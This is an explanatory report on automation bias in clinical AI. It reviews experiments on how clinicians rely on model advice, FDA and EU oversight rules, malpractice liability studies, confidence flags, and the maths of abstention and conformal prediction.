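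That conclusion is probably too generous, because the physicians had few right answers to give up. If they were right on about 11.5% of the images for which the model was wrong, copying every wrong prediction would have lowered their accuracy on those images by at most 11.5 points. The lay people started at about 70%, so their accuracy could fall much further. A physician's switch from a wrong guess of eczema to the model's wrong answer would also not show up in the accuracy figures.

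A comparison with 320 medical students gives better evidence that expertise matters. The students did the same task as the physicians and relied on the model more, whether it was right or wrong. But one measure in this comparison has a similar problem. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they were right only on images that the model also got right. A student who never looked at the model's answer could meet that definition just by finding the other images too hard.

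Among physicians given written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the model's answer before giving their own. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. However, final accuracy did not differ between the two orders, and in the Milan mammogram study, radiologists who had formed their own opinion first still followed about a third of the wrong advice.

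Written explanations did help physicians in one way, by making their own confidence match their accuracy better, even when the model was wrong.

### Rules that rely on independent review

Under US law, software that supports clinicians is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four criteria, which the FDA interprets in its January 2026 guidance. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as an electrocardiogram. It must work from medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline, and it must support a professional's decision instead of directing it. It must also be intended to let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations.

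To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the software, a description of the data behind it, and patient-specific information, including any expected inputs that were missing. This is much more than a heatmap, so Jabbour and colleagues' experiment is not a direct test of the criterion. A tool that reads chest X-rays, as theirs did, would also be a device whether or not it met the criterion. But the criterion depends on the same idea, that a clinician who can see the basis for a recommendation will use it to catch a bad one. Lyell and colleagues' students often followed false prescribing alerts even though they had a reference that would have shown the alerts were wrong.

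Because of the word "intended", the criterion also concerns the purpose for which a company designs its software, not whether clinicians check the recommendations in practice. The FDA notes that developers may need to run usability tests in some cases, but does not routinely ask for them.

The guidance does take account of automation bias, which the FDA says increases in urgent situations, when people lack time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion. For example, a program that estimates a patient's risk of a future heart attack or stroke from blood pressure, smoking history and a blood test may avoid device requirements, but one that predicts such an event within the next 24 hours may not.

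The law firm Cooley considers this reasoning controversial. Its *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) points out that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work and that the FDA supports its concern with a single paper, published by an aerospace institute in 2004. The complaint about the citation is fair, but newer clinical experiments leave little doubt that automation bias exists in medicine. The evidence that urgency makes it worse is weaker. In Aubreville's study, pathologists moved closer to the model's estimates under a countdown, but they did not abandon correct judgements for wrong advice more often than they did without one.

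Cooley also reports that the FDA has relaxed its 2022 guidance, which required exempt software to offer more than one recommendation. The agency now accepts a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate. Without a list of options to prompt a comparison, a clinician can simply accept the one given, so this change makes independent review more important.

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, names automation bias in the law itself. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, according to the European Commission's summary, *Article 14*. Among other things, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The hospital or other organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

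Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. Gaube and colleagues' radiologists thought less of advice they believed came from an AI, but still followed it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, criticises the law for making AI suppliers responsible for raising awareness, because this does not adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. A supplier can put a warning in the manual but cannot control how many scans a radiologist must read in an afternoon.

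None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including many medical devices.

### The legal cost of disagreeing with a model

Both sets of rules depend on clinicians willing to overrule a model. Research on malpractice suggests that clinicians who do so may be held liable if they are wrong. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) brought this research to wider attention in November 2026, after the two main studies had appeared in 2025 and March 2026.

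In the first study, more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented cases, one where a radiologist had missed a brain bleed and one where a radiologist had missed a lung cancer. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), just over 56% of participants sided with the patient in the brain bleed case when no AI was involved, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% when the AI had found it. In the cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the tumour.

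When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from a half to a third. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people tend to assume AI gets everything right without this information.

The second study used the brain bleed again, with 282 participants and an AI that had flagged the scan correctly. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care after reading the scan once, with the AI's result already available, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it once before seeing the result and again afterwards. The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions. The participants were favoring a more careful procedure,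 which takes longer and might not have led to a better diagnosis.

When software marks a scan but the radiologist sees nothing there, the legally safest course is to order another test. An unnecessary scan or biopsy is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, but if the radiologist dismisses a correct mark, that mark becomes evidence for the plaintiff. Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." This predictably leads to defensive medicine, in which patients bear the cost and anxiety of tests that their doctors don't believe they need. In automation bias terms, the law would encourage commission errors that end in false positives.

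The incentive is weaker when the software marks nothing. A radiologist who agrees with it and misses a cancer appears to face slightly less legal risk than one who had no AI, but the difference in the brain bleed case was only about six percentage points. A radiologist who suspects a cancer that the software missed still has good reason to investigate. Radiologists may search an unmarked image less thoroughly, and liability does little to correct this.

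Participants read only a short summary, but real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. Most malpractice claims settle before they reach a jury, and courts have set few precedents on AI. In the invented cases, the AI was right whenever it disagreed with the radiologist. No participant judged a doctor whose reliance on a false alarm led to a harmful operation, so the studies cannot show whether juries would punish overreliance as readily as they punish a mistaken refusal to follow the software.

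Doctors' fear of liability may matter more than what juries would do. Bettelheim reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. A doctor on trial could then cite the product's error rates, the kind of information that made the mock jurors more lenient.

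## Whether showing a model's confidence corrects trust

Clinicians given a heatmap or written explanation still have to work out whether the prediction is right. A confidence flag needs less interpretation because it estimates how likely the prediction is to be right. If clinicians follow the model when confidence is high and rely on their own judgement when it is low, they should accept most of the correct predictions and reject many of the wrong ones. For this to work, the flag has to be accurate, clinicians have to respond to it, and their judgement has to be better than the model's on low-confidence cases.

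### Trust and reliance

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described three ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting it. In abuse, designers and managers automate a task without regard for the people who have to work with the result, which can lead to both misuse and disuse. Misuse and disuse are close to overreliance and underreliance, but identifying them doesn't require knowing what the person would have decided alone.

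False alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the condition is. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and an alarm goes off for 90% of them and 10% of everyone else. About 11 in 12 alarms are then false, and staff who start to ignore the alarms are reacting to that error rate.

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) explains why people's attitude of trust may not match their behaviour, which is how much they rely on the automation. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time all affect whether trust leads to reliance, so a questionnaire about trust cannot replace a record of what people did.

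Lee and See also distinguish three ways trust can match an automated system's capability. Calibration is whether the level of trust is too high, too low or about right. Resolution is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes. A doctor who trusts a model almost equally whether it is right 60% or 95% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. For example, a doctor might trust a model's pneumonia score but not its heart failure score, or trust both less after the hospital buys a new scanner.

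Telling clinicians that a model is right 85% of the time can improve only their overall level of trust in it. A confidence flag is meant to raise or lower their trust for each patient.

### Calibrated confidence in ten cases

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches the model's accuracy. For example, a model that shows 80% confidence in each of its predictions for ten patients is calibrated if it is right about eight of them, overconfident if it is right about only six, and underconfident if it is right about all ten.

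Ten cases are too few for a clinician to check whether a model's confidence flag is reliable. A model with a true accuracy of 80% will get six or fewer right out of ten about one time in eight by chance. A clinician who sees four errors in ten confident predictions therefore can't tell whether the flag is wrong or the errors were due to chance.

Calibration alone doesn't make a confidence flag useful. Two calibrated models might each be right about eight of ten patients. If the first shows 80% confidence for every patient, the clinician can't tell from the flag which two predictions are wrong. The second might show 100% for five patients and be right about all five, then show 60% for the other five and be right about three. Both of its errors are among the predictions marked 60%, so the clinician knows which ones to check.

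An overconfident flag can make overreliance worse, even when the clinician reasons sensibly. Suppose a clinician working alone would get seven of the ten patients right, while the model gets six right but shows 80% confidence for each. If the clinician knows their own accuracy is about 70%, they have good reason to follow the model, and would get six right by always doing so. If the flag had shown 60%, the same reasoning would have led them to keep their own judgement and get seven right. The overconfident flag harms only clinicians who take it into account.

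A confidence flag that is calibrated on average can also be badly overconfident for some patients. With a model like Jabbour and colleagues' age-biased one, for example, this could happen for the oldest patients.

### Trust improved but accuracy did not

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early test of confidence flags. In it, 72 online workers predicted whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status. After 20 practice cases, they judged 40 more, each time making their own prediction and then choosing between it and the model's.

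Half of the participants saw the model's confidence expressed as how often it is correct on similar people ("N times out of 10"). The researchers checked that these numbers matched the model's accuracy. They also chose equal numbers of cases from five confidence levels between 50% and 100%, so participants met many more uncertain predictions than they would have in a random sample.

Showing the model's confidence changed participants' behaviour as intended. Participants who could not see it switched to the model's prediction about equally often at every confidence level, while those who could see it switched more often when it was above 80% and seemed to switch slightly less often when it was below 60%. The pattern held even when participants had to choose whether to hand the decision to the model without seeing its prediction. But showing confidence did not make their final decisions more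 accurate.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same cases were difficult for the participants and the model. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every confidence level. When the model's confidence was high, participants had usually reached the same answer already, so showing them the confidence could change few decisions. When its confidence was low, participants were right to doubt it, but their own answers were no more accurate.

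Someone who uses only the confidence flag to choose between their own answer and the model's should follow the model at every confidence level where it is more accurate than they are unaided on the same cases. They can do better than the model alone only if they are more accurate than it at some confidence level, and in this experiment people never were. The same comparison matters for designers who withhold predictions below a confidence threshold, because those cases then go to a person who may be less accurate than the model.

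Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage over the model by withholding marital status, the most informative fact, from the model and telling them so. This made no clear difference, perhaps because the reduced model was almost as accurate as the full one. Each combination of conditions had only nine people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

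Clinicians may have more to contribute than online workers guessing incomes, and the participants in Rainey and colleagues' experiment did on the X-rays that the model got wrong. But they all saw the model's confidence, as a percentage, together with its diagnosis, so the experiment cannot show whether the percentages helped.

### Overconfidence that people did not notice

Zhang and colleagues used a well-calibrated model, while *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of poor calibration. In the first experiment, 126 people decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average confidence was 60% in one, 70% in another and 80% in the third. Participants did ten practice tasks and then 30 more, without being shown the correct answers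 to any of them.

Only 26% of participants with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. Their misuse rate, a measure of how much wrong advice people adopted, was 41%, compared with 28% for participants with the calibrated AI. They also adopted more advice overall, but it improved their accuracy by only 7.2 percentage points, compared with 11.9 for the calibrated group. The additional advice they adopted therefore seems to have done more harm than good. Participants with the underconfident AI rejected more of its correct advice, and their accuracy improved by 6.5 points.

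In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on each practice task. This time, 74% recognised the overconfident AI, and misuse fell to 32%. But people also rejected more good advice, and their gain of 8.0 points did not differ significantly from the gain without a warning. They lost trust in the AI's predictions as well as its confidence, even though the predictions were as accurate as before.

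Hospitals would do better to recalibrate the flag than to warn staff about it. A warning that "this model is overconfident" doesn't help a clinician identify which predictions to doubt. A more precise warning, such as "when it shows 80%, expect 70%", might work better, but showing 70% in the first place would make more sense.

Even with a perfect flag, people have to compare the model's confidence with their own, and they may misjudge themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject advice they should have taken. It also reports that Ma and colleagues found that people whose self-confidence better matched their accuracy relied on advice more rationally. A clinician in the ten-patient example who is right 70% of the time but believes it is 90% would reject a calibrated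 model's advice at 80% confidence, and would be right less often as a result.

### Learning to reinterpret a flag

People who use a model every day might learn to correct for its overconfidence without a warning. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 online participants. In each of 50 rounds, participants saw coloured dots for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their judgement was correct.

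There were in fact equal numbers of dots of each colour, so participants could not solve the task themselves and could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant. The AI was "right" half the time, so always trusting it or always doubting it would score only 50%.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of AI confidence. The table gives the typical confidence for right and wrong answers, calculated from the study's settings, and how often participants judged the AI correctly in the first and last ten rounds.

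| Type of confidence | Typical level when AI right | Typical level when AI wrong | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants with the overconfident AI did badly at first but ended up as accurate as those with the standard AI. They accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds and only 19% in the last ten. By the end they accepted 92% of its right answers, so they had not simply become more suspicious.

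Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model that has two quantities for each person. If *c* is the confidence shown and *v* is how likely the person thinks the AI is to be right, then

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is baseline trust, which raises or lowers trust at every level of confidence, and *w* is sensitivity to the confidence shown. They roughly correspond to Lee and See's calibration and resolution. A person takes the flag at face value if *b* is 0 and *w* is 1, and ignores it if *w* is 0.

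After each round, the person compares *v* with the outcome, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. *b* and *w* then change in proportion to the difference, and *w* changes more when the confidence shown was further from 50%. Participants started with an average *b* of 0.60 and *w* of 0.69, so an AI that showed 80% seemed about 83% likely to be right. If it then turned out to be wrong, *b* would drop to 0.22 and *w* to 0.63, using the learning rates that Li and Steyvers estimated for the overconfident AI. The next time the AI showed 80%, the person would think it about 75% likely to be right.

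Over 50 rounds with the overconfident AI, average baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while sensitivity rose to nearly 3. Participants had learned to discount the AI's confidence overall and to pay more attention to differences in it. Li and colleagues' warning did not achieve this in the photograph task. Li and colleagues' participants had much less to learn from, because they had feedback on only ten tasks and the confidence stayed within 15 points of its average.

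Participants had more trouble learning to interpret reversed confidence. By the end, 44% of that group still judged the AI correctly no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Most of that 44% had stopped trusting high confidence but had not started to trust low confidence. No company would deliberately sell a model with reversed confidence, but something similar could happen for a few patients if a model is most confident when it relies on a misleading shortcut.

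The experiment shows that people can learn to reinterpret an AI's confidence, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Even the standard AI was not calibrated in the usual sense. Under the researchers' settings, it was right about 96% of the time when it showed 60% confidence, while the overconfident AI was wrong about 99% of the time at that level. Someone who found the right confidence cut-off could judge 97% of the answers correctly. A clinical model's confidence separates right from wrong predictions much less cleanly.

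Participants also saw about 25 errors in roughly nine minutes. A clinician whose model is wrong 5% of the time would need about 500 cases to see as many, and would have to learn that each was an error. Li and Steyvers point out that learning would probably be harder with delayed or missing feedback, and that they did not test whether it lasts beyond one session. Their participants also had no opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's. A clinician's own opinion could make errors easier to spot, or make a wrong prediction more convincing when the two agree.

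### Feedback from patients instead of a right answer

Doctors often learn whether a patient recovered but not whether the model's prediction was correct. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) studied learning from this kind of indirect feedback in two experiments with 223 physicians recruited online. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

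The labels were unrelated to whether patients recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct ratings were 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

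| | Labelled high sensitivity | Labelled low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| **Effective drug** | | |
| Patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Average rating (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| **Useless drug** | | |
| Patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Average rating (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The best policy was to treat everyone when the drug was effective, but 44% of patients labeled low-sensitivity did not receive it. When the drug was useless, physicians still believed that it worked, and that it worked better for patients labeled high-sensitivity.

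When physicians act on a wrong label, the results can seem to support it. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive would recover, compared with about 14 of the other 30, only because more of the first group received the drug. To discover this, a physician had to compare the two labels separately among treated and untreated patients. But at those rates, only about three patients labelled highly sensitive went untreated, which left little basis for comparing the untreated patients.

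This does not explain the second experiment, where about 21 of 30 patients in each group would recover whatever the physicians did. The physicians had to notice that patients did just as well without the drug. Those who gave it more often rated it as more effective, which fits a known illusion in which people credit a treatment for recoveries when both are frequent.

These results are compatible with Li and Steyvers' findings. The AI in Vinas and colleagues' study showed no confidence, so physicians had no flag to reinterpret. They also had to infer whether the AI was right from recoveries that depended on their own decisions, while Li and Steyvers' participants were told after every round. The feedback doctors get with many clinical tools is closer to what the physicians had. A doctor who withholds a drug because a model predicts a poor response never sees how the patient would have done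 with it.

The physicians had some reason to defer to the AI. They knew nothing about the disease, and Vinas and colleagues accept that doctors usually have good grounds to follow an established classification. The researchers had not told them whether anyone had tested the AI, and some might have been more sceptical if it had been labelled experimental. But these reasons justify their treatment decisions better than their ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

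The effect also may not be specific to AI. The same researchers had earlier found it in members of the public who saw wrong labels without any mention of AI, and neither experiment with physicians included a group that saw no labels. In the first physician experiment, physicians' stated views of the AI's reliability had no significant effect on how often they gave the drug, so stated trust again predicted behaviour poorly.

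### Nurses who accepted wrong advice and dermatologists who ignored good advice

A pilot study by Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, also showed a clear gap between trust and reliance. Fifty-nine nurses and nine physicians each read 21 short cases with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation. The AI's advice was deliberately wrong in 11 of the cases. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it and then learned whether it was right.

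On average, participants rated their trust in wrong recommendations 0.77 points lower than in right ones, on a scale from 1 to 7. Yet they accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748). They rejected about 16% of the right ones, a figure that includes some cases where time ran out before they answered. Participants seem to have been uneasy about the wrong recommendations, but often not enough to reject them.

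Direct feedback did not obviously help. The first wrong recommendation came fifth, after four right ones, and 41% of participants accepted it. They accepted 51% of the later wrong recommendations. The cases differed, so this does not show that people became less careful, but there is no sign that they learned to reject errors. One possible reason is that the AI did not display its confidence. In Li and Steyvers' terms, feedback could lower participants' baseline trust but could not make them more sensitive to confidence flags. If they had become more suspicious of every recommendation, they would have rejected more of the right ones too.

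Choudhury and colleagues did not ask participants for their own diagnosis first, so some who accepted wrong advice may have reached the same diagnosis without it. The nurses may also have had little experience of diagnosing such cases alone. Participants reported their own professions to the panel company that recruited them, and nobody checked these reports independently.

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists in Germany to judge whether each of 24 skin lesions was benign or malignant. The dermatologists, who had an average of 15 years' experience, placed a slider between 0 ("definitely benign") and 100 ("definitely malign"), then saw the AI's position on the same scale and could move their own. The researchers told them that the AI was 80% accurate, and it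 was wrong on five of the 24 lesions.

By Schemmer and colleagues' measures, the dermatologists kept their first answer 85.6% of the time when it was right and the AI's advice was wrong, but switched only 10% of the time when their answer was wrong and the advice was right. Their accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9%, whereas always following the AI would have given them 79%.

The scoring probably slightly exaggerates how often the dermatologists rejected the AI's advice. The researchers counted any answer from 41 to 60 as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from 20 to 55 on a malignant lesion, more than halfway toward the AI's 80, would count as having rejected the advice. But such large moves were rare, and on average the dermatologists moved only about a tenth of the distance toward the AI's answer.

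Several differences could explain why the nurses followed so much more advice than the dermatologists. Choudhury and colleagues point to expertise and the type of task. The dermatologists also committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, though doing the same gave the radiologists in Milan little protection. The dermatologists had the more accurate AI, so accuracy does not explain why they followed less advice. Dermatologists with longer experience relied less on the AI, and those who trusted it more relied more on both its right and wrong advice.

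Küper and colleagues placed each of the AI's answers at a random distance of 15 to 25 points from one end of the slider, whether the answer was right or wrong. A position of 83 suggests more certainty than 76, but the difference gave no information about which answers to doubt. The experiment therefore cannot show how dermatologists would respond to a confidence flag that did give this information.

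The study does show how much a confidence flag could have helped. Dermatologists gave up a correct answer to follow wrong advice in 82 of the 5,352 decisions (1.5%), and kept a wrong answer despite correct advice in 1,245 (23%). Showing low confidence when the AI was wrong could have prevented at most the 82 errors. Showing high confidence when it was right could have prevented up to 1,245, but only if it persuaded experienced dermatologists to change their minds.

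## How a model decides when to abstain

Abstention withholds a doubtful prediction instead of relying on the clinician to discount it, so designers have to decide in advance how uncertain a prediction must be before the model withholds it. Most methods compare a confidence score with a threshold.

### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the optimal rule for a system that can decline to classify a case. Suppose that a wrong prediction costs 1, a right one costs nothing and an abstention costs *c*. If the model's best answer for a patient has a probability *p* of being right, giving that answer has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, whereas abstaining always costs *c*. The model should therefore predict only when

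1 − *p* ≤ *c*, or equivalently *p* ≥ 1 − *c*

If an abstention is a fifth as bad as an error, the model should predict only when its answer is at least 80% likely to be right. On a yes-or-no question, the more likely answer always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so a model should never abstain if an abstention is more than half as bad as an error.

Choosing *c* is the hard part because it has to include both the mistakes clinicians make on the withheld cases and any extra time they spend. If clinicians get 25% of those cases wrong and the extra time counts as 0.05 of an error per case, *c* is 0.30 and the threshold is 70%. Clinicians find some cases harder than others, so no single value of *c* suits every case, and some newer rules also model the clinician.

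Some errors are also more serious than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives the general rule, which is to abstain when the expected loss from predicting exceeds the loss from abstaining. Suppose the loss is 5 for missing a disease, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for abstaining, and let *q* be the probability that the patient has the disease. Predicting "no disease" then has an expected loss of 5*q*, and predicting "disease" has an expected loss of 1 − *q*. The model should rule the disease out when *q* is at most 10%, diagnose it when *q* is at least 50%, and abstain in between. It would therefore abstain when a patient has an 85% chance of being healthy, but diagnose the disease when a patient has a 60% chance of having it.

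The derivation treats *p* as the true probability, but a model gives only an estimate. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimates contain errors, and a separate threshold for each class works better. For instance, if a model overstates its confidence about pneumonia but not about heart failure, a single threshold accepts too many wrong pneumonia predictions.

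### Coverage and selective risk

Few hospitals could put a number on *c*. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the problem by asking the user for a tolerable error rate instead. Their approach needs two quantities:

coverage = cases with a prediction / all cases

selective risk = wrong predictions / cases with a prediction

Each confidence threshold gives one value for coverage and one for selective risk, and plotting these pairs produces the risk-coverage curve. If the confidence score is useful, selective risk falls as coverage falls, because the model withholds its least reliable predictions first.

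Suppose a model is right on 90% of cases. A perfect confidence score would rank all its errors below all its right answers, so the model could answer 90% of cases without error by abstaining on the rest. With a score unrelated to accuracy, the error rate on the cases it answered would stay at 10% however many it withheld. Most real models fall between these extremes, but for some, abstaining on low-scoring cases raises the error rate on the rest.

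*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives an example from the records of 10,000 hospital stays, in which a model had to assign each stay to one of 12 care pathways.

| Confidence threshold | Coverage | Accuracy on covered cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 34.8% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% |

A model that is correct about a third of the time reaches 98.6% accuracy when it abstains on more than 99% of patients. The accuracy of a selective model therefore means little unless its coverage, the share of patients for whom it makes a prediction, is also known.

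### Setting a threshold with an error guarantee

A designer could try many thresholds on past cases and choose one with an error rate below the target. Some thresholds will look good by luck, however, and do worse on new patients. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure allows for this:

1. Choose a target error rate, such as 2%, and an acceptable chance *δ* of exceeding it, such as 1 in 1,000.
2. Take a set of cases that the model did not train on and for which the right answers are available, and sort them by the model's confidence.
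3. Place a trial threshold in the middle of the list. Count the *n* cases at or above it and the *k* errors among them.
4. Calculate an upper limit on the true error rate. This is the rate *b* at which the chance of seeing *k* or fewer errors in *n* cases would be only *δ*.
5. If the limit is below the target, lower the threshold to cover more cases. Otherwise raise it. Halve the remaining range each time until the search ends.

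In symbols, the limit in step 4 is the value of *b* that solves

Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *b*^*j* × (1 − *b*)^(*n* − *j*) = *δ*, summed from *j* = 0 to *k*

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* cases from *n*. Every trial threshold is another opportunity for a lucky result, so the procedure divides *δ* by the number of trials, which is 13 for a list of 5,000 cases.

If the model makes no errors above the threshold, the equation reduces to (1 − *b*)^*n* = *δ*. With one threshold fixed in advance and *δ* at 5%, a designer needs 59 covered cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. A small hospital may not have that many confirmed cases of an uncommon disease.

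Geifman and El-Yaniv tried the procedure on a standard set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, using about 5,000 to set the threshold and another 5,000 to test it. With a target error rate of 1%, the model classified 78.6% of the test photographs, abstained on the rest, and was wrong on 0.92% of those it classified. With a 5% target, it classified 96.0% and was wrong on 4.86% of them.

Guarantees can also be too cautious. *ShiftGuard* (2026) used the same photographs and aimed for an error rate of 5%, but the actual rate was about 2% because its guarantee had to hold for 315 combinations of methods, thresholds and targets at once. As a result, the model withheld good predictions it could have shown.

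The guarantee applies to the average error rate over all covered cases, so it can hold even if the model does badly on a small group of patients. It also applies only to the model's predictions, not to the decisions clinicians make after seeing a prediction or an abstention.

### Returning several diagnoses instead of none

Conformal prediction returns a set of plausible diagnoses instead of just one. This is useful because a model's output may not separate two diagnoses but may still give good grounds for excluding the other ten. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the standard version, which starts with about 500 cases that the model did not train on.

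For each of these cases, the designer calculates a score by subtracting the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis from 1. The score is near 0 when the model did well and near 1 when it was badly wrong. For the set to include the correct diagnosis 90% of the time, the designer sorts the 500 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 451st (90% of 501, rounded up). If that score is 0.85, the software lists every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

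Suppose the model gives one patient a 60% chance of pneumonia, 25% of heart failure and 10% of a blood clot in the lung. The set would contain pneumonia and heart failure. For another patient with a 95% chance of pneumonia, the set would contain only pneumonia, which is the same as an ordinary prediction. A set that listed every possible diagnosis would give the clinician no more information than an abstention.

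Researchers also call the 90% figure "coverage", but here the word means the share of sets that contain the right answer, not the share of cases with a prediction. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor. If its scores were random noise, the sets would still contain the right answer 90% of the time, but they would be too large to use. The 90% is an average across all cases, and Angelopoulos and Bates warn that this simple version tends to include the right answer less than 90% of the time for hard groups of cases and more than 90% of the time for easy ones.

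In cancer classification, *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) found that the set of possible labels contained the right one for 79.7% of the samples that the model's top prediction got wrong. For one breast cancer patient, the set included labels that disagreed about HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment, which indicated that the patient needed another test. But the 79.7% is hard to interpret without the size of the sets, because larger sets are more likely to contain the right label. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared sets for images of cervical cells with labels chosen by several experts. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones.

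It is also unclear what a clinician should do with a prediction set. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a lung cancer study, recommends treating an ambiguous set as a sign that the measurements are inconclusive and responding with closer monitoring or more tests. That is sensible, but it does not help a doctor who must treat the patient today. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a set is not well defined, whereas a calibrated probability has a clear use in weighing possible harms. A set containing pneumonia and heart failure looks the same whether the model gives them 60% and 25% or 45% each, though those two patients may need different treatment.

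### A worked example with 1,000 cases

The following numbers are invented. A model makes a diagnosis in 1,000 cases, and its confidence is medium or low in 300 of them. The designers know how often clinicians would be right in those 300 cases without the model.

| Model's confidence | Cases | Model right | Clinicians right alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 679 (97%) | not needed |
| Medium | 200 | 160 (80%) | 150 (75%) |
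| Low | 100 | 61 (61%) | 70 (70%) |

The designers can let the model predict in every case, defer the 100 low-confidence cases to clinicians, or defer all 300. This example assumes that clinicians accept every prediction they see and decide the deferred cases as they would without the model.

| Deferred | Coverage | Selective risk | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10.0% | 900 |
| Low confidence only | 90% | 6.8% | 909 |
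| Low and medium confidence | 70% | 3.0% | 899 |

Deferring the 100 low-confidence cases avoids 39 errors by the model and adds 30 by clinicians, for nine fewer errors overall. Deferring the next 200 as well more than halves the selective risk, but ten more patients get a wrong diagnosis because clinicians are less accurate than the model in those cases. A designer who looked only at the risk-coverage curve would choose to defer all 300, the worse option, because the curve leaves out clinicians' errors on deferred cases.

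Chow's rule leads to the same choice if it ignores clinicians' time and sets *c* to their error rate. For the low-confidence cases *c* is 0.30, so the model should answer only if it is at least 70% likely to be right. It is right only 61% of the time, so it should abstain. For the medium-confidence cases *c* is 0.25, which lowers the threshold to 75%, and the model should answer because it is right 80% of the time.

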